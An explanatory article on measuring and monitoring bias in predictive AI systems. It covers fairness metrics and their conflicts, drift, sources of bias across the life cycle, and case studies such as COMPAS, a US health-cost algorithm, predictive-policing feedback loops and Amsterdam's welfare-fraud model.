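# Monitoring AI systems for bias, from the training data to live use

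## What bias means and how it is measured

Banks, hospitals, employers and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to estimate something they do not yet know about a person, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or whether a patient has a disease. The system takes facts about the person, called features, and returns a score or a yes-or-no flag. A group is people who share an attribute such as sex, age band, race or nationality, and an intersectional group shares several attributes, such as women over 60. The system's errors can affect one group more than another. Monitoring for bias means measuring such differences before release and during use, and acting on the ones that matter.

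### Two meanings of the word

In statistics, bias is systematic error. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, contrast it with random error, which balances out over many cases. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high is biased in this sense, even though the error is the same for everyone. In public debate, the word mostly means unequal treatment of groups or unequal performance between them. The international standard ISO/IEC 24027, quoted in *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024), uses this second sense, defining bias as a "systematic difference in the treatment" of some objects, people or groups compared with others.

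Data can reflect inequality even when it contains no errors. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) imagine a dataset that measures crime perfectly. A statistician would find no bias in it, but the crime rates would still reflect social conditions, including how the law defines crime, and a policy based on them could perpetuate those conditions. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) notes that designers sometimes want a system to treat groups differently because group membership affects the right answer. A model of breast cancer risk that ignored sex, for example, would predict poorly. A gap, meaning the difference between two groups on a stated measure, therefore needs an explanation, and whether it is unfair is a separate judgement.

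Gaps can arise at any point in a system's life cycle, which Schwartz and colleagues divide into four stages. In pre-design, an organisation frames the problem, decides whether AI is a suitable tool and identifies data. In design and development, it chooses and trains a model. The third stage is test and evaluation, and the fourth is deployment, when the system goes into use. A finer division separates data collection from training and adds stages for updating and retiring the model. The stages repeat, since experience in use feeds into the next version.

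### Counting errors by group

An invented system flags people for follow-up in two groups, A and B, with 1,000 members each. Over time, 200 people in A and 100 in B turn out to have the outcome the system should predict. Sorting each group by who was flagged and who had the outcome gives four counts, called a confusion matrix. The other rows of the table are calculated from those counts.

| | Group A | Group B |
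|---|---|---|
| True positives (flagged, have the outcome) | 160 | 80 |
| False negatives (not flagged, have the outcome) | 40 | 20 |
| False positives (flagged, do not have the outcome) | 80 | 90 |
| True negatives (not flagged, do not have the outcome) | 720 | 810 |
| People flagged | 240 | 170 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Precision | 67% | 47% |

The true positive rate, or sensitivity, is the share of people with the outcome whom the system flags (160 of 200 in A and 80 of 100 in B). The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom it flags (80 of 800 in A and 90 of 900 in B). Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct. Statistical parity holds when the system flags the same share of each group. Here it does not hold, because the system flags 24% of A and 17% of B. Overall accuracy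 is 88% in A and 89% in B, so someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the system serves the two groups about equally well. Disaggregated evaluation means reporting performance separately for each group, using measures that distinguish between kinds of error.

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) points out that several of these measures compare the model's average output in two sets of people. Comparing everyone in group A with everyone in group B tests statistical parity. Comparing only the people in each group who have the outcome tests whether the true positive rates are equal.

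Many systems return a risk score instead of a flag. These scores are usually expected to be calibrated, meaning that the predicted risk matches how often the outcome occurs. About 30% of the people who receive a score of 30% should have the outcome, and this should hold within each group. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) give a medical example in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. If doctors offer a biopsy to every man whose estimated risk of high-grade prostate cancer is at least 10%, a model that overestimates risk will lead to many unnecessary biopsies. If it overestimates risk for only one group, the men in that group will undergo those unnecessary biopsies.

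### Why the measures conflict

On error rates, the invented system performs identically in A and B. On precision it does not, and a flag on a member of B is wrong more often than it is right. Both descriptions are correct. Group B has more people without the outcome and fewer with it, so the same two error rates yield more false flags and fewer true ones. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, wrote the relation as an equation. With *p* for the share of a group that has the outcome, it reads:

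false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × true positive rate

For A the right-hand side is 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8, and for B it is 0.111 × 1.125 × 0.8. Both come to 0.10.

Suppose the developer wants a flag to be equally reliable in both groups, and raises precision in B to 67% while keeping the true positive rate at 80%. False positives in B must then fall from 90 to 40, a false positive rate of 4.4%, and the system would flag people without the outcome more than twice as often in A as in B. B's false positive rate cannot stay at 10%, because 90 false flags at 67% precision would require 180 correct ones, and only 100 people in B have the outcome. Statistical parity would require flagging 240 people in B. With the same 80 true positives, 160 of those flags would be false, and precision would be 33%.

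The same arithmetic lay behind the best-known dispute in the field, over COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk that a criminal defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the developer, answered that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both races. Chouldechova examined records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County and found support for both claims. In those records 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool with equal precision for both groups had to have unequal error rates. Critics had said ProPublica set the cut-off for "high risk" too low, but the imbalance persisted at the higher one they preferred. The reoffending rates are also open to challenge, because the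 records count arrests. Mitchell and colleagues observe that people whom the police arrest more readily will look more criminal in the data.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that risk scores can meet three fairness conditions at once only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same outcome rate. The conditions are calibration within each group, an equal average score across groups among people who have the outcome, and an equal average score across groups among those who do not. Even meeting all three approximately requires being close to one of those two cases. The proof makes no assumption about how the scores are produced, so it also applies to human assessors.

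The theorem can sometimes be avoided, because it concerns a single output. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) does this by requiring calibrated scores, and equal error rates for the flags produced by applying a cut-off to those scores. Another way is to give each group its own cut-off. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with outcome rates of 50% and 30%, where lowering the second group's cut-off to 0.30 raises its false positive rate to 26.9%, the same as the first group's. The rates become equal because more people in the second group are wrongly flagged, and two people with the same score can now be treated differently because of their group.

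So an organisation has to choose which gap to watch, and it is sensible to base that choice on which error does harm. For a screening test that leads only to a second look, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests comparing missed cases. For detention, it suggests comparing false positives, who are people held who would not have offended. For a clinical score that a doctor reads against one threshold, it suggests comparing calibration. Chouldechova considers statistical parity well suited to hiring and admissions but hard to justify for predicting reoffending. Mitchell and colleagues mention that statistical parity also has the advantage of not using the recorded outcome, so it can still be measured when that record is untrustworthy. The purpose of the flag also matters, because if a high score brings help instead of a penalty, the people harmed are those the system misses.

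Even then, a single figure is not enough to establish whether a model is biased. Ferrara (2026) points out in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that a model can favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the effects cancel out in the totals. In small groups, chance alone can also produce a gap.

### Predictions and decisions

A flag or score is a prediction. A member of staff often decides what happens to the person, using the prediction as one piece of information among several. The gap between groups in these decisions may therefore be smaller or larger than the gap in predictions.

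The clearest figures come from child protection. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool scores reports of possible maltreatment, and workers decide which to investigate. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, calculated that the tool's scores alone would have sent 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children to investigation, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Workers using the tool investigated 50.2% of Black children and 43.1% of white children, a gap of 7.1 points. The first pair of figures is simulated, because the tool was never run without workers. A re-analysis with corrected county data still found a smaller gap when workers made the decisions. However, the tool had earlier looked more accurate overall than the workers, and with the corrected data it looked slightly less accurate than they did.

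*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool on 4,681 cases. Teams that could consult the tool investigated low-scoring Black children less often than teams without it, and children's hospital admissions for injury fell by 21%. Workers did not simply follow the score. Only about 4% of the children were Black, so the racial findings are less certain than the overall result.

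Human review does not always help. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) describes an experiment in which human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. Grimon and Mills think it mattered that their workers had information the tool lacked and discussed each case as a group, which may partly explain why the results differed. An organisation needs to record both the model's output and the final decision to tell whether its staff are correcting a gap or adding to it.

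### Two forms of drift

Drift is a change over time in the cases a system receives or in how their features relate to outcomes. In the first form, the mix of cases changes but the relation stays the same. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) gives the example of recognizing cars in different weather, which changes the images but not what counts as a car. In the second form, the same features come to imply a different outcome, as when a new treatment lowers the risk of death for patients whose recorded features match those of earlier patients. The first form is usually called "covariate shift" or "virtual drift" and the second "real drift". Some authors use "concept drift" for both forms, and others use it only for the second.

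An analyst can detect a change in incoming cases from the features alone, but detecting a change in the relation between features and outcomes usually requires the true outcomes, according to *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026). Those outcomes may take months or years to arrive.

Both forms often occur together in real systems. Van Calster and colleagues review the example of EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. In data on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland, average predicted mortality was 5.6% in 2001, while observed mortality was 4.1%. By 2011, predicted mortality had risen to 7.6% and observed mortality had fallen to 2.8%. Patients had become older, and surgical care had probably improved. The model's ability to rank patients by risk showed no systematic decline, so a check of ranking alone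 would have missed the growing gap between predicted and observed mortality.

Those figures cover all patients together. Fairness drift occurs when a change reaches one group before another and the gap between them shifts. It can happen even while error rates stay fixed. If the outcome rate in the invented group B rose from 10% to 20%, with the same true and false positive rates, precision in B would rise from 47% to 67% and the precision gap would disappear without any change to the model. A shift in outcome rates can also create a gap where a test found none. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) cites research by Deho and colleagues that linked drift in models of student learning to bias.

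### What a test before release describes

A test before release describes one model on one dataset at one time. Van Calster and colleagues call a single validation study "only a snapshot", for reasons that apply to place as well as time. In a study of ovarian tumours across 17 centres, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, against 10% elsewhere, a difference large enough to alter precision even if error rates stayed the same. Measurement varies too. A model that predicted hip fracture from X-rays separated fracture from non-fracture cases fairly well in its own test, scoring 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. When researchers compared cases matched on patient characteristics and on hospital details such as the scanner, the score fell to 0.52, which suggests that much of the model's apparent performance came from circumstances that another hospital might not share.

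Once a system is released, its use changes the outcomes that the test measured. If doctors act on a high risk score and prevent the illness, the patient's record shows no illness, and the prediction looks like a false alarm. Developers also update their models, and populations change. Chugg and colleagues give both as reasons to repeat audits for as long as a system is in use.

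## How bias enters at each stage of a system's life

Two models can be biased against the same group for different reasons. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes a medical researcher whose model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. The model improves for women after she retrains it with more records of women who had heart attacks. Her colleague's model, which rates applicants for laboratory jobs, rates women lower than men, and adding more women's records doesn't change this. The first model had too few women to learn from, while the second learned from people's prejudiced ratings, so the extra records added more of the same prejudice.

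Suresh and Guttag sort the causes of bias by the stage of a system's life at which they arise. The first version of their framework, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), had six categories, and the 2021 revision has seven. The categories overlap, and one system can have several of these problems at once.

### Sources in the data

Historical bias arises when accurate data reflect an unequal world, as in the perfect crime records that Mitchell and colleagues imagined. A real example is word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words and that software learns from large collections of text. They strongly associate "nurse" with words for women and "engineer" with words for men, and embeddings trained on text from one decade reflect the stereotypes of that decade. Chatbots and translation programs that use them can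 repeat these stereotypes. An accuracy test will not reveal historical bias, because the output matches the statistics of the world and still does harm. To recognize it, the developer needs to know how people in the field have treated the affected group in the past.

Representation bias occurs when the data contain too few examples from part of the population. This can happen when a developer collects data in Boston for a system that will run in Indianapolis. The data may also come from the right population but include few examples of a small group, such as pregnant people in a dataset of adults aged 18 to 40. Or the sampling may be uneven, as when records of an infectious disease cover only the patients who seemed ill enough to test. ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled images, took about 45% of its images from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. A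 model trained on it was markedly worse at recognising bridegrooms in pictures from Pakistan or India. Representation bias causes higher error rates in groups with few examples, and adding more examples from those groups lowers the rates. Developers can look for such groups before training by testing the data's coverage.

Measurement bias arises when the data record something different from what the developer wants to know. The COMPAS data, for example, use arrests to measure reoffending. Medical records similarly use diagnosis as a stand-in for having a condition, and doctors miss some conditions more often in some groups. Measurement bias shows up when a model's predictions match the record but differ from a second measure of the same thing, more for one group than for another. Collecting more data of the same kind will not help, which is why the colleague's extra records of women made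 no difference.

### Sources in the model and its tests

Aggregation bias arises when one model serves groups for whom the same facts mean different things. Researchers who studied Twitter posts by gang-involved young people in Chicago hired people from the community to interpret them. Some emojis and hashtags had local meanings, and some phrases that looked aggressive were lyrics by a local rapper. A general-purpose language tool would have misread these posts. One sign of this bias is that the same features predict different outcomes in different groups, so a model fitted to one group alone works better for that group than the shared model. Making predictions independent of group membership will probably not solve the problem, because the model then has even less information about which meaning applies.

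Learning bias comes from choices about how to train the model. Differentially private training, for example, limits what a model can reveal about any individual in its data, partly by reducing the influence of unusual records. This makes the model less accurate for underrepresented groups. Pruning, which removes parts of a model to make it smaller, has a similar effect, because the smaller model keeps what it learned about the most common features. If the accuracy gap between groups widens when the training method changes but the data stays the same, that suggests learning bias.

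Evaluation bias occurs when the test data do not represent the people the system will serve. Dark-skinned women made up 7.4% of the images in Adience and 4.4% of those in IJB-A, two common benchmarks for facial analysis. A program that got only those women wrong would still score about 96% on IJB-A. Buolamwini and Gebru's study of commercial programs exposed the problem by reporting results separately for combinations of sex and skin type. A system with this kind of bias scores well on the benchmark but does poorly for a group in a more balanced test. The bias can affect a whole industry, because developers use the same benchmarks to choose between models.

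### Sources in use

Deployment bias arises when people use a system differently from the way its developers intended. Developers built criminal risk tools to predict future offences, but some courts have used the scores to help decide sentence lengths. A developer who tested only the predictions would miss the effects on sentencing. Signs of deployment bias include use for a purpose that nobody tested, and a gap between groups in final decisions that differs from the gap in scores, as in the child protection figures from Allegheny County.

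Suresh and Guttag treat everything between the prediction and the decision as one step. In practice there can be several steps, some of them before the prediction. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examines about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies at Barcelona's public employment agency. An analyst there turns an employer's vacancy into filters and keywords, searches the commercial platform TalentClue, and chooses a shortlist from the results. The agency doesn't record why the analyst chose the keywords, whom the search left out, or why the analyst rejected a candidate.

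Overall, women and men had statistically indistinguishable outcomes. For jobs with mid-range salaries, however, women reached the shortlist at 79% of the rate for men. No candidates aged 55 and over appeared in the records, although that age group made up 15.6% of the city's labour force. An audit of the platform alone could not have explained these results, because a keyword can exclude people before any ranking.

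### The choice of goal

The framework begins with data collection. It treats a poorly chosen label as measurement bias, but it has no separate stage for deciding what the system is for or whether to build it. That decision, which belongs to the pre-design stage that Schwartz and colleagues describe, can create a large gap even when every later stage goes well.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial system that US health organisations use to choose patients for extra care. This care, which includes dedicated nurses and additional appointments, is meant for people with complex health needs. The system predicts how much a patient's care will cost in the coming year. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualify automatically, and those above the 55th are referred to their doctor for consideration. The study covered 6,079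 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital.

The system predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of risk scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. This happened because Black patients received less care for the same level of illness. They cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimated their need, even though the system did not use race as a feature.

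To measure how much this affected selection, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation with the cutoff at the 97th percentile. They replaced the healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Black patients' share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health, which isn't available when a model makes its predictions. The researchers also trained new models on the hospital's data. The top group was 14.1% Black when the model predicted cost and 26.7% Black when it predicted chronic conditions. These two figures are a better guide to what a developer could have achieved by changing the target.

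The developer had reasons to choose cost as the target. Insurance claims record it well, one aim of these programmes is to save money, and other systems of this kind predicted it too. A drawback of predicting chronic conditions instead was that the patients selected accounted for 12.1% of all costs, against 16.5% for those in the cost model's top 3%. Doctors' judgement made little difference to the share of Black patients. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, close to the 18.3% that a random choice among patients with the same scores would have given.

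### Feedback loops and later updates

A feedback loop forms when a system's decisions determine which data it receives next. Suresh and Guttag briefly give the example of a factory that watches one site more closely, finds more errors there, and so watches it even more. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) model this mathematically for a police force with one officer and two areas, A and B.

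Suppose both areas have the same amount of crime, and the officer finds an incident on one visit in ten in either area. By chance, the records start with six incidents in A and four in B. The steps are then as follows.

1. The officer divides his visits in proportion to the recorded incidents. Of the next 100 visits, 60 go to A and 40 to B.
2. On average, he finds six incidents in A and four in B.
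3. He adds them to the records, which now show 12 and 8.
4. The split is still 60 to 40, so he divides the next 100 visits in the same way.

The new records seem to confirm that area A has more crime, but the two areas' records differ only because the officer went to A more often. The problem gets worse if he always goes to the area with more recorded incidents, because he then never visits area B again. PredPol, a commercial program, follows a similar rule, sending officers each day to the areas with the highest predicted crime.

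| Visits so far | Recorded incidents, visits in proportion (A / B) | Recorded incidents, always the higher area (A / B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 / 4 | 6 / 4 |
| 100 | 12 / 8 | 16 / 4 |
| 200 | 18 / 12 | 26 / 4 |

These figures are averages, and individual runs vary by chance. Ensign and colleagues prove that, under the proportional rule, the long-run split of patrols is random and its distribution depends only on the starting counts. More patrols do not bring it closer to the true split of crime. If the areas differ slightly, with incidents on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, the process eventually sends every patrol to B, although B has only 52% of the crime. This happens very slowly. If each area starts with 100 recorded incidents, B receives about two-thirds of the patrols after 2.8 million visits. The more immediate danger is therefore a false difference that persists, or a rule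 that always picks the area with the highest score.

Residents' reports weaken the loop because they arrive whether or not an officer is present. If reports and the officer's own discoveries have equal weight, the formula in the study gives B 53.6% of patrols, about one percentage point more than its share of crime. That calculation assumes that residents of both areas report crime at the true rate, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge many reasons to doubt this. Comparing the two kinds of record is still useful, because if the officer's discoveries concentrate in one area and residents' reports do not, a loop may be the cause.

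The same problem affects lenders, who learn about repayment only from people who received a loan, and employers, who learn about performance only from people they hired.

Suresh and Guttag's framework also covers updates thinly. They draw the life cycle as a loop, but none of their seven sources of bias is specific to updates. Each new version goes through the earlier stages again, with data that the previous version helped to produce, and it can change the gap between groups even if overall accuracy improves. Changes outside the system can also affect this gap. In Barcelona, the difference between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Galdón-Clavell had no access to TalentClue's matching logic, so it is unclear whether the software, the analysts or the candidates had changed.

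### The Amsterdam welfare model

Amsterdam had problems at almost every stage when it tried to build a fair model for checking welfare applications. The attempt is unusually well documented because the city gave journalists the model and ran their tests on its own data. The main accounts are Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, which sets out the analysis, and a news story that the Pulitzer Center republished as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

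The city began designing the model, called Smart Check, in 2019. Caseworkers reviewed each application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements and visit applicants at home. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The goal was for Smart Check to take over the first review, send fewer people to investigators and find a higher share of applications with errors. A council of benefit recipients and advocates opposed the project. In March 2022 it wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that the experiment was disproportionate. Its earlier comments had led the city to drop some features, including age.

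**The training data.** The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. More than 50% of these cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first covers only people who were already under investigation. Even so, the training data contained a much higher share of suspicious cases than the population the model would be used on. The city also admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had wrongly labelled members of one group more often, the model could learn to do the same.

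The first Smart Check model used 15 features, such as assets and previous benefits, but not sex or nationality. It flagged any application that scored above 0.56. The city tested it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts rechecked the flagged ones, without consequences for the applicants. The results by nationality depended on the measure used.

| First model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
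|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants were worse off on the first three measures, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this dataset and 47% of the Dutch ones had the label, so the conflict between measures that Chouldechova described was unavoidable. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly. By that measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag a man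 than a woman.

The city also measured bias in its caseworkers' decisions, which organisations rarely do. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

**Reweighting.** To correct the model, the city changed how much each training case counted. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formula. A case's weight is the share of the data that its combination of group and label would make up if the two were unrelated, divided by the share it actually makes up. Suppose that 40% of training cases are non-Western, half of all cases have the label, and 24% are non-Western with the label. If group and label were unrelated, that last figure would be 20%, so each of those cases gets a weight of 20/24, or 0.83. Non-Western cases without the label make up 16% of the data and get a weight of 20/16, or 1.25.

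Amsterdam weighted its cases in the same direction. Labelled cases counted for less if the person had a non-Western nationality and for more if they had a Western one, and the city did the reverse for cases without the label. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. But the city had corrected only for nationality. The gap between men and women remained, and full-time parents, whom the first model already wrongly flagged more often than other applicants, fared even worse. The difference in the share of flags that were wrong also grew.

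According to Lighthouse Reports, the city piloted the reweighted model on almost 1,600 live applications from June to August 2023. The city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, gives the dates as April to July. Under the procedure in that entry, an enforcement employee checked each flag before a full investigation, and another employee made the final decision on the benefit. The results were close to the opposite of the first model's.

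| | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Almost no difference | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The model also failed at its main task. It increased the number of investigations, and the applications it flagged were barely more likely to be worth investigating than those the caseworkers flagged.

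In late November 2023, the city official responsible for social affairs told the council that he was stopping the pilot. (Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* gives autumn 2024, but the two fuller accounts agree on November 2023.) The project manager had wanted about 12 more months of testing. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. It went back to using caseworkers, even though its own analysis had found their decisions to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The register entry now lists the model as out of use but still includes the pre-pilot claim that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

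### Why the gap reversed

Part of the failure was that the model flagged too many people. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the cut-off was too low for live applications, and the training data support this explanation. If 7% of applications were truly worth investigating instead of 50%, and nothing else differed, a score of 0.56 would mean a real probability of only about 9%.

It is less clear that a higher cut-off would have removed the gap. Changing a cut-off can affect groups differently, because their scores are spread differently. The city gave the journalists counts of correct and incorrect flags for each group instead of individual scores, and those counts do not show what would have happened at another cut-off.

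Reweighting may have contributed, since it made the model more likely to flag Western applicants and less likely to flag non-Western ones. Simulations by Ionescu and colleagues show how such a change can move errors from one group to another. The minority group in the simulations had a higher true rate of the outcome, 13.5% against 10%. Reweighting increased the share of that group's cases the model missed by 6 percentage points, or about 82 more cases per 10,000 members. This increase accounted for about three-quarters of the apparent improvement in fairness, and overall accuracy hardly changed. However, the simulations used accurate labels and measured missed cases, whereas Amsterdam's labels were doubtful and the city measured wrongful flags.

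The weights alone also cannot explain the reversal. The same reweighted model showed almost no nationality gap before the pilot, and it still wrongly flagged men more often than women. Something else must have differed between the two sets of results.

More than a year passed between the end of the first test period and the pilot, so the mix of applications may have changed, which could have produced different errors. Checking this would require case-level records from both periods, which European data protection law prevented the city from sharing.

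Another possibility is that the caseworkers' bias influenced the results. In the pilot, the model's errors affected the same groups as the caseworkers' errors, women and Dutch nationals. But the training labels cannot fully explain this, because the first model learned from the same investigations and made the opposite errors. Staff also decided which of the pilot's flags were wrong. If they confirmed flags on women or Dutch nationals less readily, the model would appear more biased against those groups than it was. The published results are not enough to separate the model's errors from those of the staff who checked it.

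Chance is also hard to rule out, because neither account gives a margin of error for the 22% figure. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, a 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from just below zero to about 7 percentage points, so there might be no real gap. If it wrongly flagged 30% of the men and 36.6% of the women, the interval would run from about 2 to 11 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

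Even the starting point is slightly uncertain. When the city repeated parts of its analysis for the journalists, it could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and its results for the reweighted model differed somewhat from those in its bias report. Accounts of the pilot also differ. The Pulitzer Center story describes a human reviewing the same applications alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports describes the model as fully replacing the caseworkers' review, leaving the city with nothing to compare the model against.

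The city could still narrow down the causes if it has kept the individual records. It could run the first and the reweighted models on the same pilot applications to see how much the weights mattered. It could also have reviewers recheck a sample of those applications, without knowing the applicant's sex or nationality or whether the model had flagged the case, to see how much depended on the staff's judgement.

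## Checking whether a dataset covers the people a system will serve

An organisation can find many gaps in a dataset before it trains a model. It needs the records, a list of the groups that matter and some figures on the people the system will serve. The checks show which groups would have too few cases for a model to learn from or for an evaluator to measure errors.

Suppose a region wants to predict which people with diabetes will develop eye disease. Of its 10,000 past records, 300 (3%) come from a group that makes up 12% of people with diabetes in the region. If 5% of the group's members develop the disease, the dataset contains 15 positive cases from the group. A dataset of the same size that matched the population would contain 60.

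### Choosing the reference population

The 12% figure is based on everyone eligible for eye screening. The region could instead compare its records with the people who attend screening, or with the patients of the one clinic that will use the system first. Dividing the group's share of the data by its share of the reference population gives a different result for each of these populations.

| Reference population | Group's share of it | Ratio for a dataset with 3% |
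|---|---|---|
| Everyone eligible | 12% | 0.25 |
| People who attend | 4% | 0.75 |
| Patients at one clinic | 3% | 1.00 |

The reference population should be the people the system will serve. If the system stays at the one clinic, 3% is about right, but for a regional system it is far too low. Attendance is a trickier reference because distance, cost or language may keep some people away. Comparing the data only with people who attend misses those who don't, so a public service should also compare its data with everyone eligible.

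*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) sets out the recommendations of STANDING Together, an international effort to make the limits of health data visible. It recommends that developers show that their data represent the population the system is intended for, and that they name in advance the groups at risk of worse performance or harm, drawing on published research, specialists and people with relevant experience.

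Reference figures can be out of date or describe another place. Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care*, advise checking for this and blending the figures with the dataset's own shares if they don't fit. But if a group's share is 12% in the reference and 3% in the dataset, an equal blend sets a target of 7.5%, which hides half of the shortfall if the reference was correct. It is safer to repeat the comparison with each plausible reference.

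### Proportional representation and coverage

A dataset represents a group proportionally when the group's share of the records matches its share of the reference population. It covers the group when it includes enough of the group's cases to learn from and test on. A dataset can meet either condition without meeting the other, as these versions of the screening dataset show.

| Dataset | Group's share | Group's records | Positive cases | Positive cases in a 20% test set |
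|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 records, as collected | 3% | 300 | 15 | 3 |
| 10,000 records, proportional | 12% | 1,200 | 60 | 12 |
| 1,000 records, proportional | 12% | 120 | 6 | about 1 |
| 100,000 records, as collected | 3% | 3,000 | 150 | 30 |
| 10,000 records, oversampled | 30% | 3,000 | 150 | 30 |

The 1,000-record dataset is proportional but nearly useless for this group. In the 100,000-record dataset, the group's share is a quarter of its share of the population, yet that dataset covers the group better than either proportional one. *Representation Bias in Data* (2022), a survey of the field, says that data should reflect the population a system will serve but must also include enough examples from the less common parts of that population.

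The terms in this literature are easy to confuse. The survey's "representation rate" compares groups with each other, not with the population. *Explanatory Debiasing* (2025) gives a medical example in which 150 patients have moderate disease, a rate of 0.30 relative to the largest category, which therefore has 500. If the coverage test requires at least 200 patients per category, the moderate cases fail. The severe cases pass because there are 250 of them, even though their rate is only 0.50.

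Oversampling means collecting more data from a group than its share of the population would give. It is the right choice when a proportional sample would include too few of the group's cases, or when those cases vary so much that a model needs more of them. In the screening example, proportional collection would leave 12 positive cases for testing. Each one the model missed would lower the measured true positive rate by more than eight percentage points, so a gap between groups would be hard to measure.

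Oversampling has to bring in new people, because copying the 300 existing records raises the group's share without adding to its 15 people with the disease. The region must also correct for oversampling when it calculates figures for the whole population. With the group at 30% of the records instead of 12%, each of its records should count as 0.4 of a record and each of the others as about 1.26.

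Weighting existing records, like copying them, adds no information about a group. If a group should make up 12% of the records but makes up only 3%, a weight of 12/3, or 4, just makes it count for its proper share. Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An also cap weights at the 95th percentile. If a developer calculates that percentile over records, a group with only 3% of them can lose its correction entirely, because the cap falls to the weight given to everyone else's records.

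Their results were mixed. On US hospital records, a model with weights and extra information about missing values narrowed the largest gap between racial groups in the share flagged, from 0.206 to 0.124. But error rates became less equal, with the measure of equality falling from 0.444 to 0.291, where 1 means equal. On Medicare claims, the gap in the share flagged grew slightly. Because the model included both changes at once, the effect of the weights alone is unknown.

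### Combinations of attributes

A dataset can have plenty of women and plenty of people over 60 but hardly any women over 60. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) describes a way to search for such gaps.

1. Someone who knows the field chooses the attributes, sorts continuous ones such as age into bands, and sets a minimum count.
2. A program counts the records for each single value, then for pairs of values, and so on.
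3. When a combination falls below the minimum, the program lists it and skips everything more specific. If there are too few women over 60, there must also be too few women over 60 in any one town.
4. The expert removes combinations that are unrealistic, such as teenagers with graduate degrees.

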